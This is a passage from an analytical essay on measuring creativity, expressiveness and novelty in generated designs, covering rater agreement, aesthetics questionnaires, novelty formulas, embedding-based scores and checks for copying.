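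Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence that agreement depends on how different the designs are. Designers in their study could say that one screen was "better" or "much better" than the other. They agreed more about the winner on the types of screen where "much better" answers were more common, with a correlation of 0.774 across twenty types. They agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time about screens such as logins and media players.

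Small panels make it harder to tell error from taste. Five people choosing at random would split three to two on 62.5% of pairs and agree unanimously on about 6%. Zhu and colleagues' designers split three to two on 46.6% and were unanimous on 17.3%. They clearly shared some preferences, but a single three-to-two split gives very little evidence about the two designs. The designers' average tau ranged from 0.103 to 0.224 depending on the criterion, close to the values Zhu and colleagues calculated for people ranking sushi (0.144) and films (0.216).

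Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the remaining disagreement came from individual noise or from camps with opposed tastes. They counted cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings by five judges produce a cycle for about 21% of briefs. The designers' rankings produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, and the researchers concluded that there were no camps.

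This conclusion is too strong. Suppose three of the five judges always prefer dark designs and two always prefer light ones. The three outvote the two on every pair, so the majority's ranking is theirs and contains no cycles. The test can therefore miss a panel divided into two camps, though it can detect one divided into three or more.

### What repeat ratings would show

In the group that judged aesthetics, one designer belonged to the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria. That designer may have had unusual taste or may have been careless. To find out, one could show the designer the same designs in a different order some weeks later, after enough time to forget the first ratings. A careless judge would often contradict the earlier ratings, while a judge with unusual taste would mostly repeat them.

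Repeat ratings would also show how much of a whole panel's disagreement is taste. Once a researcher has adjusted for severity, ratings vary because of differences between designs that all judges recognise, each judge's lasting taste, and error that changes from one occasion to the next. The correlation between two judges' ratings estimates the share of variation that comes from the differences all judges recognise. The correlation between one judge's ratings on two occasions estimates that share plus the share from taste, so subtracting the first correlation from the second leaves the share from taste.

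Suppose two judges correlate at 0.25. If each correlates at 0.75 with their own earlier ratings, taste accounts for half of the variation in their ratings and error for a quarter. If that second correlation is only 0.30, taste accounts for 5% and error for 70%. Agreement between the judges is the same in both cases, so neither W nor alpha can distinguish them.

Hopkins and colleagues report no repeat ratings. Peng and colleagues came close to collecting some when thirteen of their designers returned to explain their choices on 106 pairs where opinion was almost evenly divided. The designers gave plausible reasons, such as preferring light or dark colours, or sparse or dense screens. But they could see their earlier choices, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would choose the same way again. People can also find a good reason for a choice they nearly didn't make, and the researchers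 noticed that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding.

The same study does offer indirect evidence of lasting taste. If disagreement were only noise, a designer's past choices would predict their other choices no better than anyone else's would. The researchers trained a small model on each designer's choices, and these models predicted the same designer's other choices with 60.2% accuracy. A model trained on all twenty designers' choices had twenty times as much data but reached 57.5%. The advantage is small, and it disappeared when the individual models were trained only on which screen the designer preferred and not on how strongly. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably taste, but this method can't measure how much.

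### Averaging, discarding or reporting the spread

Suppose six designers rate the originality of two posters from 1 to 7.

| Poster | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlit swimmer | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Lit window | 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean. It is low for the swimmer, which all the designers find moderately original, and high for the lit window, which half find highly original and half find unoriginal.

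Averaging makes the two posters look equal. That is reasonable if the disagreement is error, because the mean is then the best estimate of the designers' shared opinion. If the disagreement is taste, the mean describes an opinion of the lit window that none of the six holds. Rankings based on paired choices have the same weakness, since a design that half the judges always choose and half always reject wins as often as one that everybody finds average. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) combines 4,311 blind votes by 68 designers into one ranking of this kind, though it also publishes separate rubric scores.

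Researchers can also discard contested items, as TasteBench, a test of model judges, does with contested pairs. This makes sense when they need clear answers to score a model against. But doing so would remove the lit window and keep the swimmer, and if unfamiliar ideas tend to divide people, it would remove many of the most original designs.

Discarding close votes also makes agreement look higher than it was. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen designer sided with the majority 74% of the time. Without the three-to-two splits, the figure would be about 86%. If five people voted by coin toss, the same filtering would raise agreement from 69% to 83%, so high agreement on a filtered set is weak evidence of a shared standard.

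Reporting the spread shows the difference between the two posters. A pool manager who can hang only one poster might choose the safe swimmer, while one with several sites might try the lit window and see whether it draws people. With only six judges, however, the spread is uncertain, and its cause remains unknown unless some of them rate the posters again. Hopkins and colleagues advise developers to make models reliable where experts agree and adjustable where they differ. That is good advice if the experts differ in taste, but if they were only guessing between four similar pages, there is no preference for a model to adjust to.

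## Can expressiveness and sophistication be measured?

When designers choose between two posters, their votes show which one they prefer but not why. Questionnaires ask about several named qualities separately. Lavie and Tractinsky (2004) developed one such questionnaire over four studies in *Assessing dimensions of perceived visual aesthetics of web sites*, and the term "expressive aesthetics" comes from it.

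### Classical and expressive aesthetics

The two researchers started with 44 items, mostly single adjectives, and reduced them to two scales of five items each. *Facets of visual aesthetics* (Moshagen and Thielsch, 2010) lists all ten.

| Classical aesthetics | Expressive aesthetics |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Creative |
| Pleasant | Fascinating |
| Symmetrical | Original |
| Clear | Sophisticated |
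| Clean | Uses special effects |

The grouping came from factor analysis, which starts with the correlations between items. If the sites that people call clean are usually the ones they also call clear, both words may reflect a single impression, or factor. The method looks for a small number of factors that could produce all the observed correlations. It also gives each item a loading, which in simple cases is the correlation between the item and its factor. The predicted correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. If "original" had a loading of 0.8 and "sophisticated" had one of 0.7, their predicted correlation would be 0.56.

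Lavie and Tractinsky used exploratory factor analysis, which derives the groups from the ratings, and confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a particular grouping fits the ratings. The researchers named the factors themselves. "Classical" refers to ideas of order and clarity that prevailed from antiquity to the eighteenth century, and "expressive" refers to the designer's creativity, originality and willingness to break conventions.

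Two items can belong to one factor and still differ a good deal. With a correlation of 0.56, ratings of originality would account for only about 31% of the variation in ratings of sophistication. But a design's score on the scale combines all five items, which hides any difference between them. Suppose a rater scores two of the pool posters from 1 to 7.

| Item | Moonlit swimmer | Lit window |
|---|---|---|
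| Creative | 4 | 6 |
| Fascinating | 4 | 6 |
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Sophisticated | 7 | 4 |
| Uses special effects | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The two posters get the same average, although the rater finds one polished and familiar and the other plain and new. Such cases may have been uncommon among web sites in 2004, because a team skilled enough to build a refined site perhaps also had the confidence to try something unusual. Generative models make polish easy to achieve, so polish and novelty may now vary more independently. Anyone who uses the scale on generated designs should repeat the factor analysis on them before trusting the average.

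Moshagen and Thielsch also object that special effects and symmetry aren't necessarily attractive, and that it is odd for the item "aesthetic" to belong to only one of two scales that are both meant to measure aesthetics. The item about special effects is especially unhelpful for generated images, because a model can add glows and reflections to anything.

"Original" and "sophisticated" could instead be reported as separate items, but each quality would then be measured with one question. Moshagen and Thielsch warn against this because there are no other answers to average out a rater's mistakes and the result is coarse. Raters may also understand the word differently. *A domain specific language for data-centric infographics* (2022) includes a questionnaire that defines "original" as unique and "sophisticated" as elegant, well thought out and carefully planned. Those definitions would help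 raters distinguish the swimmer from the window. But raters can't see from a poster how carefully its maker planned it, and those who suspect that a machine made it may answer differently for that reason alone.

### Questionnaires that divide the qualities differently

Moshagen and Thielsch's questionnaire, the Visual Aesthetics of Websites Inventory (VisAWI), has four scales: simplicity, diversity, colourfulness and craftsmanship. "Diversity" means variety and inventiveness within one design, not differences between the designs in a set. Agreeing with one of its items, that the design "appears uninspired", lowers the score. Craftsmanship covers how skilfully the parts are put together, with items such as "the layout appears professionally designed". The full version has 18 questions and the short one has four, according to the University of Wuppertal's *VisAWI* page.

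This comes closer to what a study of generated design needs. The moonlit swimmer could score high on craftsmanship and low on diversity, and a reader would see both scores. But *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance* notes that VisAWI's diversity scale correlates highly with expressive aesthetics, and the scale has some of the same problems. An item such as "the layout is pleasantly varied" would probably count against the lit window, whose idea depends on an almost empty page.

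The User Experience Questionnaire has a scale for novelty but none for sophistication. The novelty scale's four word pairs are inventive–conventional, creative–dull, usual–leading edge and conservative–innovative (HRI Scale Database, *User Experience Questionnaire*, 2025). Users mark a point between the two words in each pair, and the answers run from −3 to +3. According to Schrepp's *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (2023), usability experts proposed 229 items and cut them to 80, which 153 people then used to rate products such as business software and phone address books. A statistical method related to factor analysis produced the final scales from their ratings.

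This questionnaire has a benchmark of 452 earlier product evaluations, with 20,190 participants in total, so a team can see whether its product's novelty score falls in the top 10% or the bottom 25%. However, the comparison is between ratings of different products by different people, and the collection isn't a sample of posters. The word pairs are also imprecise. "Dull" is more the opposite of "exciting" than of "creative", so a person might rate a design as more creative because they like bright colours. *BeauVis* (He, Isenberg and colleagues, 2022) adds that people should complete such questionnaires after using a product, which makes them a poor fit for first impressions of a picture.

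The Creative Product Semantic Scale, developed by Susan Besemer and Karen O'Quin in the 1980s, also uses pairs of opposite adjectives. It gives separate scores for novelty, for resolution (how well the product solves its problem), and for elaboration and synthesis, which includes elegance and workmanship. Resolution is close to appropriateness, and elaboration and synthesis is close to sophistication. The scale matches the standard definition of creativity better than the other questionnaires here, and it scores originality and elegance separately.

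### Separating pleasure from its causes

Blijlevens, Thurgood and colleagues (2017), in *The Aesthetic Pleasure in Design Scale*, object that earlier questionnaires mix the pleasure a design gives with the features that might cause it. Their example is VisAWI's "pleasantly varied". A question that asks about both at once can't show whether variety makes a layout pleasant. The expressive aesthetics scale has a similar problem because it combines fascination, which is a response to a design, with originality, which is one possible reason for that response.

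They solved this by asking separately about pleasure and four possible causes of it: novelty, typicality (how far a design represents its category), unity and variety. The five pleasure items ask whether a design is attractive, beautiful, nice to see and pleasing to see, and whether the rater likes to look at it. In the first study, 108 Australians rated pictures of cameras, motorcycles, chairs and websites. In the second, 591 people in Australia, the Netherlands and Taiwan rated cameras, chairs, sunglasses and sanders. Pleasure and the four causes came out as five distinct factors in both studies.

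The usual check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which Schrepp gives as the Spearman-Brown formula with questions in place of judges. The five pleasure items had an alpha of 0.98, which implies an average correlation of about 0.91 between items. That may be too high, since "pleasing to see" and "nice to see" are nearly the same question, and Moshagen and Thielsch complain that scales which repeat a question are really single items. The four novelty items ("novel", "original", "innovative" and "a new example" of its kind) had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.63.

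A high alpha means that each person answered the questions consistently, not that people agreed with one another. In the first study, respondents' agreement about which designs were pleasing was only 0.084, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when fifty of them repeated the questionnaire a week later, their scores on most of the factors correlated above 0.7 with their earlier scores, and the pleasure scores were especially stable. These repeat ratings, which the studies of professional designers lack, suggest that much of the disagreement reflected lasting differences in taste. The correlations somewhat overstate the role of taste because they also reflect each person's habit of scoring high or low, and the respondents were ordinary consumers rather than professional designers.

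### The halo effect

Raters who are asked about each quality separately may still not judge each one independently. In the halo effect, liking a design raises a person's ratings of all its other qualities. A rater who loves the deep blues of the moonlit swimmer may give it a 5 for originality without considering whether it is original.

The best-known evidence in interface design concerns usability. Ben-Gurion University's *Aesthetics* page summarises *What is Beautiful is Usable*, a 2000 experiment by Noam Tractinsky and colleagues in which people used a simulated cash machine. The machine's attractiveness affected how usable people thought it was, even after they had used it, but its actual usability did not. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* objects that few experiments have varied looks and usability separately, and that most took ratings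 after a single use. Its own experiment found that looks had no effect on usability ratings, so any effect may depend on the task and on how well people know the product.

Blijlevens and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between pleasure and perceived usability among people who had only seen pictures of the products and so couldn't have known how well a sander, for example, worked. Ratings of different qualities in generated images may be just as hard to separate, since the raters' scores in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* reduced to a single factor.

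Researchers can measure liking and subtract its influence statistically if liking raises the originality ratings. But some people like a poster because it is original, and subtracting liking would then remove part of the originality that the researcher wants to measure. The correlation between the two ratings looks the same in both cases. An experiment could distinguish them by showing one group a rough version of the lit window and another group a finished version. The idea is the same in both, so if the finished version gets higher originality ratings, polish is probably raising them. Asking different people to rate liking and originality also helps, because one person's mood can't then affect both scores, although a widely shared liking still could.

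### Novelty, typicality and complexity

*Design aesthetics* (Hekkert, 2006) lists "most advanced, yet acceptable", a phrase from the industrial designer Raymond Loewy, among four principles of aesthetic pleasure. According to this principle, people tend to prefer designs that are as novel as possible while remaining typical of their kind, so they don't always like a more novel design better.

This sounds contradictory, and the two qualities do pull against each other. In Blijlevens and colleagues' second study, novelty and typicality correlated at −0.36. But both predicted pleasure:

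pleasure = 0.25 × typicality + 0.21 × novelty + 0.44 × unity + 0.24 × variety

Each quality is measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose two designs have average unity and variety, and both are one standard deviation above average on novelty. If the first is also one standard deviation above average on typicality, its predicted pleasure is 0.46 above average. If the second is one standard deviation below average on typicality, its predicted pleasure is 0.04 below average, because its low typicality slightly outweighs its novelty.

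The lit window may resemble the first design, because it puts an unusual picture on a recognisable poster, with the hours and price where people expect them. The boiled eggs resemble the second. The formula describes averages across products such as chairs and sunglasses. Because it comes from correlations, it can't prove that making a poster more typical would make people like it more. In *The beauty of balance*, Berghman and Hekkert offer the explanation that people try to reconcile a need for safety with a need for accomplishment.

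Unity has the largest weight in the formula, which may be the most important result for measuring creativity. It counts for twice as much as novelty, so a coherent cliché can easily please people more than a fresh idea with a loose layout. If this also holds for posters, a model may be winning preference votes because its designs are orderly, and training models on those votes would reward novelty only weakly.

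Visual complexity is also hard to separate from novelty. In the same study, novelty and variety correlated at 0.71, and the variety items asked whether a design was "rich in elements" and made of different parts. Busy designs therefore tended to look new, or new ones tended to be busy. This overlap also affects the link between novelty and pleasure. Multiplying each number in the formula by that quality's correlation with novelty splits the overall correlation of 0.36 into 0.21 from novelty itself, 0.17 through variety, 0.07 through unity and −0.09 through typicality. The variety component is nearly half the size of the overall correlation.

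Moshagen and Thielsch describe the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that people prefer a moderate amount of stimulation, and that complexity and novelty both add to it. Extra detail could therefore make a plain poster more pleasing and a crowded one less so. A model that fills every corner with waves, stars and reflections might score well for originality without producing a new idea, while the lit window would lose marks for its restraint. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing designs with similar amounts of detail, measured, for instance, by the density of edges in each image.

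### Expressiveness as something conveyed

None of the five expressive aesthetics items measures what a design expresses. The funeral notice with its black border and single lily would score low for originality and special effects, even if it clearly conveyed grief. Hekkert's account explains why a scale for aesthetic pleasure would miss this. It limits aesthetic experience to sensory pleasure. It treats the recognition of "expressive characteristics" as part of a product's meaning, and emotion as another part of the experience.

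Asking people what they feel doesn't solve the problem either, because a reader can see that the notice conveys grief without feeling any. Blijlevens and colleagues asked respondents about fourteen emotions, but the answers reduced to one positive and one negative factor, and the positive factor correlated at 0.72 with pleasure. Two factors are too few to distinguish a poster that conveys quiet from one that conveys excitement. Viewers could be shown the pool poster without its text and asked to pick the intended mood from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a higher score would show that the picture conveys something specific.

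Two recent tests of generated interfaces measure things other than expressiveness and sophistication. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses eight rating dimensions defined with professional designers: colour, typography, imagery, layout, component consistency, style consistency, wording quality, and fit between image and text. Most of these are closer to classical than to expressive aesthetics, so its finding that even leading models' pages reach only moderate quality is about craft. *UI-Bench* (2025) relies mainly on experts' blind choices between sites, which don't show why the experts preferred one site to another.

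Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do score expressiveness in their Ekphrasis benchmark, presented in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, but they define it differently again. Ekphrasis tests written plans for pictures. For each of 400 briefs, a language model writes a one-sentence idea and a description of 100 to 140 words. A judge then compares pairs of models' plans for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty. To judge expressiveness, human annotators answered the question "Which Visual Description gives a more concrete and stable mental image?" A description is good if two readers would imagine nearly the same picture from it. Annotators were told to ignore novelty, fit to the brief and atmospheric language.

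By this standard, "a pale blue rectangle, low on a black sheet, with white type inside it" is more expressive than "a haunting invitation to the night". This is a sensible test of whether an artist or an image generator could work from the plan, but it doesn't measure mood. An exact description of a blank tax form could score very well, so "specificity" would be a clearer name.

The narrow definition makes expressiveness easier to separate from novelty. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on expressiveness, each with an expected win rate of 80%. Kimi K2.6 led on novelty with 75% but reached only 57% on expressiveness. Across all fourteen models, the published scores for the two qualities correlate at about 0.78, largely because the five lowest-ranked models did badly on both. Among the other nine, the correlation is about −0.1. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but there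 is no sign that the models that produced better visual detail also produced more novel ideas.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the comparisons behind these scores, and it was least consistent on expressiveness. When it judged the same pairs twice, its answers on expressiveness matched 67.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for novelty. It also favoured whichever description came first, and the longer description won 66.8% of the time. The preference for length may be reasonable, since a longer description has room for more visible detail, but it could also reward padding.

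Three annotators agreed fairly well when they judged the three qualities together, with a kappa of 0.596 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). Designers choosing between app screens agreed much less, at 0.248, perhaps because good taste is harder to recognise than concreteness. The annotators also had an easier task, since some pairs included one model from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.

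Luo and colleagues also had an image generator draw 240 of the plans, and annotators judged 179 of the pictures faithful to their text. In other comparisons using only faithful pictures, people's clear preferences matched the ranking of the written plans in 142 of 147 pairs. The pictures came from two top, two middle and two bottom models, which made many of the differences large. People gave one overall preference for each pair, so these results can't establish whether a more "expressive" description leads to a more expressive picture.

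## How can novelty be calculated from the designs themselves?

Ratings and questionnaires record what people think of a design. A calculation can compare the lit window poster with other posters directly, given a reference set and a rule for measuring difference. The choice of set can matter more than the rule. Suppose the pool's manager has twenty posters, and the lit window is the only one with all its text inside a small rectangle. If the manager instead compares it with posters by a class that admires it, and fourteen of the twenty posters in that set, including the lit window, use the same layout, then the layout is no longer unusual.

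Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, give a simple formula for the rarity of a feature:

S = 10 × (T − C) / T

A feature's novelty score is 10 × (T − C) / T, where T is the number of designs in the set and C is the number that share the feature. In the first set, only one poster in 20 uses the lit window's layout, so the layout scores 10 × 19 / 20, or 9.5. In the second set, 14 of the 20 posters use it, so it scores 10 × 6 / 20, or 3.

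### Counting rare features

Shah and colleagues score the novelty of each feature of a design and add up the scores, giving more weight to the important features. They tried this on 46 devices from a student contest. Every device used the same materials and the same volume of compressed air, and the one that travelled farthest won. Propulsion and medium of travel (land, air or water) each had a weight of 0.35, type of motion had 0.20, and the number of pieces had 0.10. The most common device, a one-piece wheeled vehicle pushed along the ground by a jet of air, scored 3.28. A device that released all its pressure at once to fling a projectile scored 8.46.

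These scores correlated at 0.62 with the students' ratings of one another's devices, but one entry makes that figure doubtful. According to the text, students and independent judges considered a catapult one of the two most unusual entries, and it tied for the highest score under the formula. Yet its average student rating in the published table is 5.43, the second lowest of the 46. The catapult flew 200 feet, nearly eight times as far as any other device, so the students can hardly have overlooked it. If the rating is a misprint, the true correlation is probably higher.

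Someone also has to choose the features and their weights. Three of the four features in the contest were obvious, and the researchers added the fourth, the number of pieces, because some devices came apart in use. A list of features for posters might include layout, colour and typeface but still miss the originality of the lit window, where the layout itself depicts something.

Adding up separate features also hides unusual combinations. Suppose type of picture and colour have equal weight, and ten of the manager's posters are blue photographs, nine are black-and-white drawings, and one is a black-and-white photograph.

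| Poster | Number in the set | Score for type of picture | Score for colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue photograph | 10 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Black-and-white drawing | 9 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| Black-and-white photograph | 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.75 |

The only poster of its kind gets the same score as the ten blue photographs and a lower score than the nine drawings. This is a serious weakness because many creative ideas are new combinations of familiar parts.

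The score of a unique feature also depends on the size of the set. It is 8 among five designs and 9.9 among a hundred, so scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. A design can also score high for being rare without being good, as the boiled eggs would. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* (Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the formula on young children's designs in which trivial solutions got high scores.

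Sorensen and colleagues add that the formula needs the same list of features for every design, which is hard to write when the designs differ widely. A poster with no text, for example, has no typeface to count. *Refined metric for a-posteriori novelty assessments* (2021) describes the problems caused by unequal numbers of features as still unsolved and proposes a correction.

Many researchers have made corrections of their own. Fiorineschi and Rotini, in *Uses of the novelty metrics proposed by Shah et al*, examined 686 papers that cite the 2003 article. Only 61 used its novelty measures in their original form, while 72 used a modified version. The original article also offers a second method, in which researchers list the expected solutions in advance and give each a score. About a quarter of the 61 papers didn't make clear which method they used. Two papers that report "novelty" on a ten-point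 scale may therefore have measured different things.

Sorensen and colleagues' own method measures how scarce an idea is both among designs for the same task and in whatever other field uses it most. A nearly black sheet may be rare among swimming-pool posters but common among horror-film posters, so it would get less credit than an idea that is scarce everywhere. This is a sensible change, although a person still has to know which other field uses the idea most.

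### Comparing a program's work with its sources

The rarity formula compares designs with others made for the same task. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, compares a program's output with the examples that influenced the program, which he calls the inspiring set. People rate from 0 to 1 how typical each output is of its kind and how good it is. Ritchie wants to know what is new for the program, so he doesn't ask people to rate novelty, which they would judge against everything they have ever seen.

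His eighteen criteria combine the two ratings with the inspiring set. Suppose a program draws on ten posters and produces twenty, four of which reproduce four of the original ten. The program has replicated 4/10, or 40%, of its inspiring set, and 1 − 4/20, or 80%, of its output is new. If judges rate twelve of the sixteen new posters as good, 75% of the new work is good. If three of those twelve are also untypical, 3/16, or about 19%, of the new work is both good and untypical. The lit window would count as good and untypical, and the moonlit swimmer as good and typical.

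Ritchie offered the criteria for researchers to choose from, but those who applied them often calculated every one. The results depend heavily on the thresholds the researcher sets for counting a work as good or typical. Ritchie describes Pablo Gervás's test of a program that writes Spanish verse. Depending on the thresholds, between 0% and 21% of its 168 stanzas counted as good but untypical.

The inspiring set is also hard to identify. Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, imagines a program that generates random black-and-white images. It compares each one with a random picture from the web and stops when the two closely match. Ventura argues that the program has no inspiring set, because the web pictures only determine when it stops, not what it draws. As the required match gets closer, the program eventually outputs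 only copies of existing pictures. Yet it passes all three criteria that still apply, including the one for novelty, because the inspiring set contains nothing it could have copied.

By contrast, a present-day image model's inspiring set is its vast training data, which outsiders often can't inspect. Ritchie's criteria also count only exact repetition. Under them, a program that moves the moon slightly to the left has produced a new poster, so a useful measure must capture how much two designs differ.

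### Novelty, value and surprise as distances

In *Using AI to Evaluate Creative Designs*, Maher and Fisher (2012) describe each design as a list of numbers and measure the distances between the lists. As an example, they compare the Bloom, a laptop that students designed for easy recycling, with a reference set of six Apple laptops.

For novelty, the researchers compared descriptive features such as screen size, memory and number of body parts. They sorted the seven laptops into two groups of similar machines and measured how far each was from the average of its group. The Bloom's distance was 1.8, while the Apple laptops' distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. For value, they compared features that buyers care about, including price, weight and the time needed to take the machine apart, which is 2 minutes for the Bloom and 45 for the others. They counted a new design as surprising if it was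 so different that it needed a group of its own. The Bloom formed its own group on descriptive features when the researchers allowed three groups, and on value features even when they allowed only two.

Under this definition, a design at the edge of a known group can be novel without being surprising. *Searching for surprise* makes a similar distinction, because surprise comes from a broken expectation and a previously unseen design doesn't always break one.

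The result depends on three rows of the researchers' table: body parts, removable keyboard and removable trackpad. Without them, the Bloom's figures differ from the basic MacBook's only in storage. The researchers acknowledge that nobody would have included those rows before the Bloom appeared, since the Apple laptops all had the same values in them. A person therefore has to notice what is new about a design before this method can measure it. The removable keyboard and trackpad also count towards both novelty and value, so the two scores aren't independent. The researchers also note that distance doesn't distinguish better designs from worse ones. A laptop that took ten hours to dismantle would also be far from the others, but it wouldn't be valuable for that reason.

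### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need to choose features by hand, because a trained network produces them. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A simple novelty score is:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest design in the reference set

If the lit window has a similarity of 0.7 to its closest match, the window's novelty is 0.3. Some researchers instead measure a design's distance from the average of the whole set, which can give a different result. If the set contains a second lit window, the first one's distance from its closest match falls almost to zero, but both windows are still far from the average because most of the set is moonlit swimmers.

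Neither version distinguishes a good idea from a fault. A sheet of television static resembles no poster, so it is likely to be far from all of them. The opposite error is to miss a new idea in a familiar style. A poster might show a moonlit swimmer in the usual deep blues, but with the moon replaced by a clock face showing the new closing time. A viewer would get the joke, but an embedding that mainly reflects a swimmer, a pale disc and a blue night would place the poster among the clichés. Rusia and colleagues found that embeddings can also fail to single out a new layout.

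Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation from a Creativity Perspective*, used embeddings to compare successive versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. They had 384 briefs, each with six real photographs for reference, and generated six images per brief. They then calculated three scores:

value = average probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the brief describes

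novelty = 1 − (average similarity between the generated images) × P

surprise = 1 − (average similarity of each generated image to its closest reference photograph) × P

P is 1 minus the average similarity between the images and the text of the brief, and is meant to discount what the images share only because the brief asked for it. In the surprise formula, that average also includes the reference photographs. The paper's "novelty" is usually called diversity, since it compares a model's images with one another, and its "surprise" is usually called novelty relative to a reference set.

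| Model | Value | "Novelty" (diversity) | "Surprise" (distance from photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.786 | 0.579 | 0.623 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 0.828 | 0.498 | 0.604 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, guidance scale 1 | 0.571 | 0.780 | 0.775 |

Value rose with each version while the other two scores fell. The drop in surprise from 1.4 to XL is not statistically significant, but the drop to version 3 is.

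The last row of the table shows the problem with noise. The guidance scale controls how closely the model follows the brief, and its default in version 1.4 is 7.5. At 1, the images largely failed to match their briefs, yet they scored by far the highest for both novelty and surprise. Wang and colleagues rely on the value score to identify such cases. A smaller reduction, to 5, gave a better balance, raising novelty from 0.579 to 0.603 while value fell only from 0.786 to 0.778.

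The formulas have a flaw that the researchers partly concede. Suppose the similarity between images and brief is 0.25, so P is 0.75. Six identical images would then score 1 − 1 × 0.75, or 0.25, for novelty instead of zero. If the images matched the brief better but were equally alike, P would fall and novelty would rise. This bias should favour the newer models, which follow briefs more closely, so it probably doesn't explain why their scores fell.

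Realism is a more likely alternative explanation for the fall in surprise. The reference images are photographs, and a newer model may come closer to them simply because it no longer draws cars with melted wheels. To rule this out, a researcher could compare the models' images after removing any with visible faults.

Wang and colleagues also had people rank the three versions on fifty samples. The novelty scores put pairs of models in the same order as people did 71% of the time, and the surprise scores did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The surprise scores matched the novelty scores, which come from a different formula, just as often as they matched people's rankings for surprise. The paper suggests that six reference photographs per brief are too few, and acknowledges that judging a single image, which might contain a metaphor, may need a larger reference set and a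 language model.

### When pixels aren't enough

Chhetri and colleagues also tried to predict by computer how people rated the novelty of the 45 images in their study. Their first method was a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from pixels. It predicted the correct novelty level between 25% and 65% of the time, and its results were unstable.

The second method looked for anomalies by comparing parts of each image with a standard collection of small photographs. The average anomaly scores were 0.64, 0.63, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.51, ordered from the images people found least novel to those they found most novel. The most novel images therefore had the lowest average anomaly score.

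The researchers concluded that novelty is a judgment about how rare something is in everyday life, which pixel statistics can't capture. For example, a photograph of a frog playing a guitar may have ordinary edges and colours. This conclusion is plausible, and the anomaly scores support it. The neural network's results are weaker evidence because it had very little to learn from. The researchers turned the 45 images into 1,800 by rotating them, but forty rotated copies of one picture add little information about novelty.

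The method that worked best was to describe people's reasons to a language model, o3, and ask it for a score from 1 to 100. After rescaling, it matched people's average ratings exactly for 49% of the images. The researchers preferred a more forgiving measure:

relative accuracy = 1 − (size of the error / largest error possible for that image)

On this measure the model scored 77%, above the 70% set as acceptable. But a program that gave every image a 3 out of 5 would score about 67% if people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, and more if they bunched in the middle. In a second experiment, with twenty online workers for each quality, relative accuracy was 90% for novelty, 76% for surprise and 72% for arousal (the strength of the emotion an image evokes). Exact matches were 67%, 13% and 4% respectively. The novelty result is good, but the other two may be only slightly better than always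 choosing the middle of the scale.

Finally, the researchers trained four simple models to predict creativity ratings from the three qualities. Relative accuracy was 77% to 78% with o3's estimates as input and 79% to 81% with human ratings. They call the two sets of predictions statistically identical, but the test only failed to find a difference. The human ratings also covered just one of the three qualities for each image, and o3 supplied the other two.

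The instructions to o3 turned the raters' stated reasons into rules. Images were to score higher if they looked computer-generated or stylised and, in the first version, lower if their backgrounds were plain. This matters for generated design because o3 reproduced people's ratings partly by adopting habits that researchers studying originality would want to exclude.

### Checking for copies

Detecting copies is an easier task and a sensible minimum test of originality. A researcher computes an embedding for each generated image, searches the training images for the closest match, and flags any pair above a chosen similarity. People must then check the flagged pairs, because similar embeddings can reflect a shared style rather than copying, as they did in the 2026 audit in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

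A match can prove copying, but finding none means little if the search covers few images, and that audit covered only 2,500. If a model trained on a billion pictures, including all 2,500, and copied one at random, the chance that the original was in the audit's set would be one in 400,000. Models tend to copy some pictures more readily than others, so the real chance could be higher, especially if the set includes famous works.

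The choice of briefs also affects the result. The copies in the 2025 paper *How Diffusion Models Memorize* came from prompts that repeated training captions, and a test that used only new briefs might have found none. A careful study would use training captions to test what a model can reproduce, and new briefs to test what a designer is likely to receive.

The similarity threshold is also a compromise. A strict threshold misses a poster that mirrors its source or changes the colours, while a loose one flags every poster of a moonlit swimmer. Copyists sometimes take only part of a design. A model could reuse the lit window's central idea in a bakery poster, with a pale yellow rectangle on black, and a search for matching images would probably miss it.

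### How often is the most novel work creative?

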